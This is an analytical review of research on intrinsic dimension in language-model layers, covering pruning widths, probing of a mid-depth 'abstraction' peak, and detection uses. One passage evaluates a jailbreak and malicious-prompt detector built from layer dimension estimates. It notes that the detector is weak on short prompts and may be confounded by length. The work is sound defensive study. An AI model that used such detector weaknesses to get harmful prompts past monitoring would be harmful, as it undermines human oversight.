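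A profile borrowed from another model did not help. Kim fitted Qwen3-8B's profile, which bulges more in the middle than Llama-3-8B's own, to Llama-3-8B and got a score of 60.53. In matching runs, uniform widths scored 60.85 and Llama's own profile scored 61.72. These are single runs, so the gap between the borrowed profile and uniform widths may be chance, but they give no evidence that a wide middle alone improves the score.

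Gains were larger in models with more uneven profiles. This is partly arithmetic, because a nearly flat profile gives nearly uniform widths and leaves little room for a difference. In three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, all with flat profiles, the gain was at most 0.44 points, which Kim does not count as an effect.

### Capacity is not computation

Kim's experiment supports a claim about capacity, that middle layers in some models make better use of extra width. The benchmark scores don't show what the layers use that width for, because they would look the same whether a layer needed many units to store facts, combine words into phrases or keep several possible continuations open.

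The results do not show that the measured widths preserve what the original layers computed. After pruning but before further training, the uniform version of Qwen3-8B scored 51.47 and the version with measured widths scored 49.92. The order reversed within the first 1,000 training steps. The uniform version also started ahead in Llama-3-8B, but not in the other two models. In the two larger models, the measured widths seem to help the pruned network relearn, possibly in a different way. Kim leaves open whether layers with high dimensionality are also the most sensitive to pruning or to small disturbances of their output.

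The rescaling argument also applies to this measure, because the activations come from the one part of a gated network where the stretch cancels exactly. Stretching a single unit far enough would make the activations nearly parallel to that unit's axis, so very few components would be enough to reach a cosine of 0.99. Pruning by the measured dimension would then make the layer very narrow, even though the stretch had not changed its function. The method works because the units in trained models are not usually scaled so unevenly.

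Some layers come close, as the comparison of two thresholds in Kim's appendix shows. The alternative rule keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance (98.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 98.4% for Gemma-3-4B), chosen so that the total width stays the same. The rules disagree most, in relative terms, in three layers where one direction holds more than 90% of the variance. In layer 2 of Qwen2.5-3B, a single component satisfies the variance rule, but even a tenth of the width gives an average cosine of only 0.73.

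A few extreme tokens could produce this pattern by giving one direction nearly all the variance. One component would then satisfy the variance rule while reconstructing almost every ordinary token badly. The cosine gives each token the same weight, whatever the length of its vector. Kim does not test whether massive activations cause the pattern.

| Model | Cosine rule | Variance rule | Uniform widths |
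|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.10 | 60.18 | 57.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.24 | 52.60 | 53.36 |

In Gemma-3-4B, the variance rule cut two middle layers from 10,240 units each to 2,176 and 128, while the cosine rule kept more than 8,000 in each. The variance-rule model did worse than the uniform one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two rules tied. Kim concludes that the cosine rule is more robust. That is reasonable for choosing widths, but the conclusion rests on one model and one training run.

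The result is weaker evidence that the cosine rule measures the capacity a layer needs. Layer 2 of Qwen2.5-3B lost most of its width under the variance rule without measurable harm, so the cosine count may have greatly overstated the width it needs. In Gemma-3-4B, almost any rule that left a middle layer with 128 units might have failed. Restoring the width of those two layers and taking the units from other layers would show whether the two account for the whole loss. Similarity to the cosine widths is also a poor guide to performance. In Gemma-3-4B, a competing rule whose widths had a correlation of −0.61 with the cosine widths scored 52.88, slightly better than the variance rule, whose correlation was 0.31.

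### The peak as an abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues make a stronger claim about the middle layers, proposing that the peak in intrinsic dimension marks a phase in which a language model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. Besides the tests with shuffled text and training checkpoints, they trained small classifiers on each layer's activations to see what information the layer contains.

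Accuracy on two tasks about the surface of a sentence, identifying its length and which words it contains, dropped around the start of the peak or during it. Three other tasks required grammar or meaning, such as noticing that two neighbouring words were swapped or that a word does not fit its sentence. Accuracy on these reached or came close to its highest level within the peak. Performance also levelled off there for classifiers of film review sentiment and toxic comments.

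The best evidence comes from OPT-6.7B, where dimensionality peaks much later than in the other models. Surface information also disappears later in this model, and accuracy on grammar and meaning levels off later. If the peak and these changes each happened at a typical depth for unrelated reasons, we would not expect them to be delayed together. This is only one model, but it makes coincidence less likely.

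Cheng and colleagues also compared models by taking each text's nearest neighbour in one model and checking how close the same two texts were in another. Layers at the peaks of different models predicted each other's neighbours well, though some layers outside the peaks did too. Within a model, neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer, so the peak does not just preserve similarities from the input.

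All this makes a good case that something changes around the peak, but it is much less clear whether high dimensionality is part of how the model analyses language. After the peak, the dimension falls but accuracy on grammar and meaning stays high, so a layer does not need a high dimension to hold this information. Cheng and colleagues answer that the model extracts the information at the peak and later layers only pass it on. That may be right, but a classifier's accuracy shows only that the information is available in a layer, not that the layer produced it or that later layers use it.

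Another, simpler explanation is possible. As the last token collects information from earlier tokens, its activation can vary in more ways, which would raise the intrinsic dimension. This mixing would also make single words and sentence length harder to recover, and relations between words easier to detect. Mixing can occur without an abstract analysis of language, though such an analysis would probably require it. The shuffling result does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations, because shuffling also changes which words end the sequences.

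Cheng and colleagues say that future work should test the causal link by removing layers and by limiting their dimensionality. A useful version of the second test would confine the activations to fewer dimensions at the dimensionality peak and at other depths, removing the same amount of variance each time. If the peak matters for abstraction in particular, restricting it should impair the model's handling of grammar and meaning more than, say, its ability to copy a recent word.

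### Predicting without explaining

Intrinsic dimension can be a useful warning signal even if nobody knows why it works. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated it in every layer of Llama 3 8B for several thousand prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens each, then trained a linear classifier on these estimates to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the entropy of the next-token predictions decoded from each layer with a method called the tuned lens, and they ran two existing safety models.

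| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Prediction entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

An accuracy of 0.90 or more from one number per layer is impressive. The comparison with the safety models somewhat favors the classifier, since it was trained on examples from each dataset and the safety models were used without further training. The classifier also transferred fairly well between datasets, especially when trained on the first or third.

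Differences between the inputs other than malice could explain the classifier's success. In the attack dataset, the harmless examples were extracts from the Pile, a general text collection, so the classifier could succeed by distinguishing prompts from ordinary documents. Length might also help it, because estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on the number of tokens. On jailbreak prompts shorter than 500 tokens, its accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.68, while the entropy classifier reached 0.88 to 0.98. On long prompts, the entropy classifier was the less accurate of the two. A stable internal signature of harmful intent should not depend so heavily on length, although short prompts also make the estimates noisier.

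Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, used a similar idea to detect wrong answers. They took the activation of each answer's last token and estimated the dimension around it from its 500 nearest neighbours among the activations of other answers. Correct answers tended to have lower dimensions. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the method ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 74.6% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 76.4% for the 13B model, compared with 69.4% and 73.6% for the best method based on output uncertainty.

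Their explanation is that a wrong answer mixes two distributions, human text from the question and model text from the answer, and so lies on a more complicated surface. To test this, they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. In their printed example, the correct answer is "James Coburn" and the model completes "James" with "Garner". The estimated dimensionality at the last token is 6.98 for the mixed answer and 4.79 for the correct one, but the average over all tokens is lower for the mixed answer, 7.0 against 7.5. One example can't settle whether the explanation is right, and this one doesn't clearly support it.

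As Yin and colleagues used more neighbours, their estimates fell from about 30 to 6 and detection improved, reaching its best when the neighbours included nearly the whole dataset. An estimate from nearly all the points is no longer local. It mostly reflects how the distances from one answer to all the others are distributed, so the method may work by picking out answers that lie in an unusual part of the dataset. Yin and colleagues correctly point out that a biased estimate is no problem for detection, but it is a problem for explaining the result by the dimension of a surface.

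Even the direction of the relationship between dimension and correctness depends on what is being compared. Among one model's answers, correct ones tended to have a lower dimension. But when Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, the average dimension rose with accuracy. A rule such as "lower dimension means more truthful" would therefore rank the answers correctly but put the training checkpoints in the wrong order.

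### What an intervention has to change

An intervention can confirm one claim while leaving a broader one untested. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first token's representation from growing, entropy rose again. This confirmed that the growth causes the low entropy, but it did not show that low entropy helps the model do anything.

A geometric pattern can also be clearest in a layer other than the one that does the computation. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how models represent numbers near the points where they gain a digit, such as from 99 to 100. Interventions on the activations mattered in early layers, where the separation between categories was still forming, rather than in the layer where it was clearest. Choosing a layer because dimensionality peaks there similarly risks missing the layers that do the computation.

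Whether a representation's shape matters also depends on what later layers do with it. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) uses a minimal model of number representations to argue that researchers should describe geometry together with the operations that act on it. On this account, the structure an intervention must preserve depends on the computation it is meant to change. The model shows that order and identity can be dissociated, but it doesn't show that this is common in large networks.

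The line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues meets this standard better than most because changing the character count in the activations moved the line break. The explanation does not depend on the count having six linear dimensions, since the evidence that the model uses the count would have been just as strong with five or eight.
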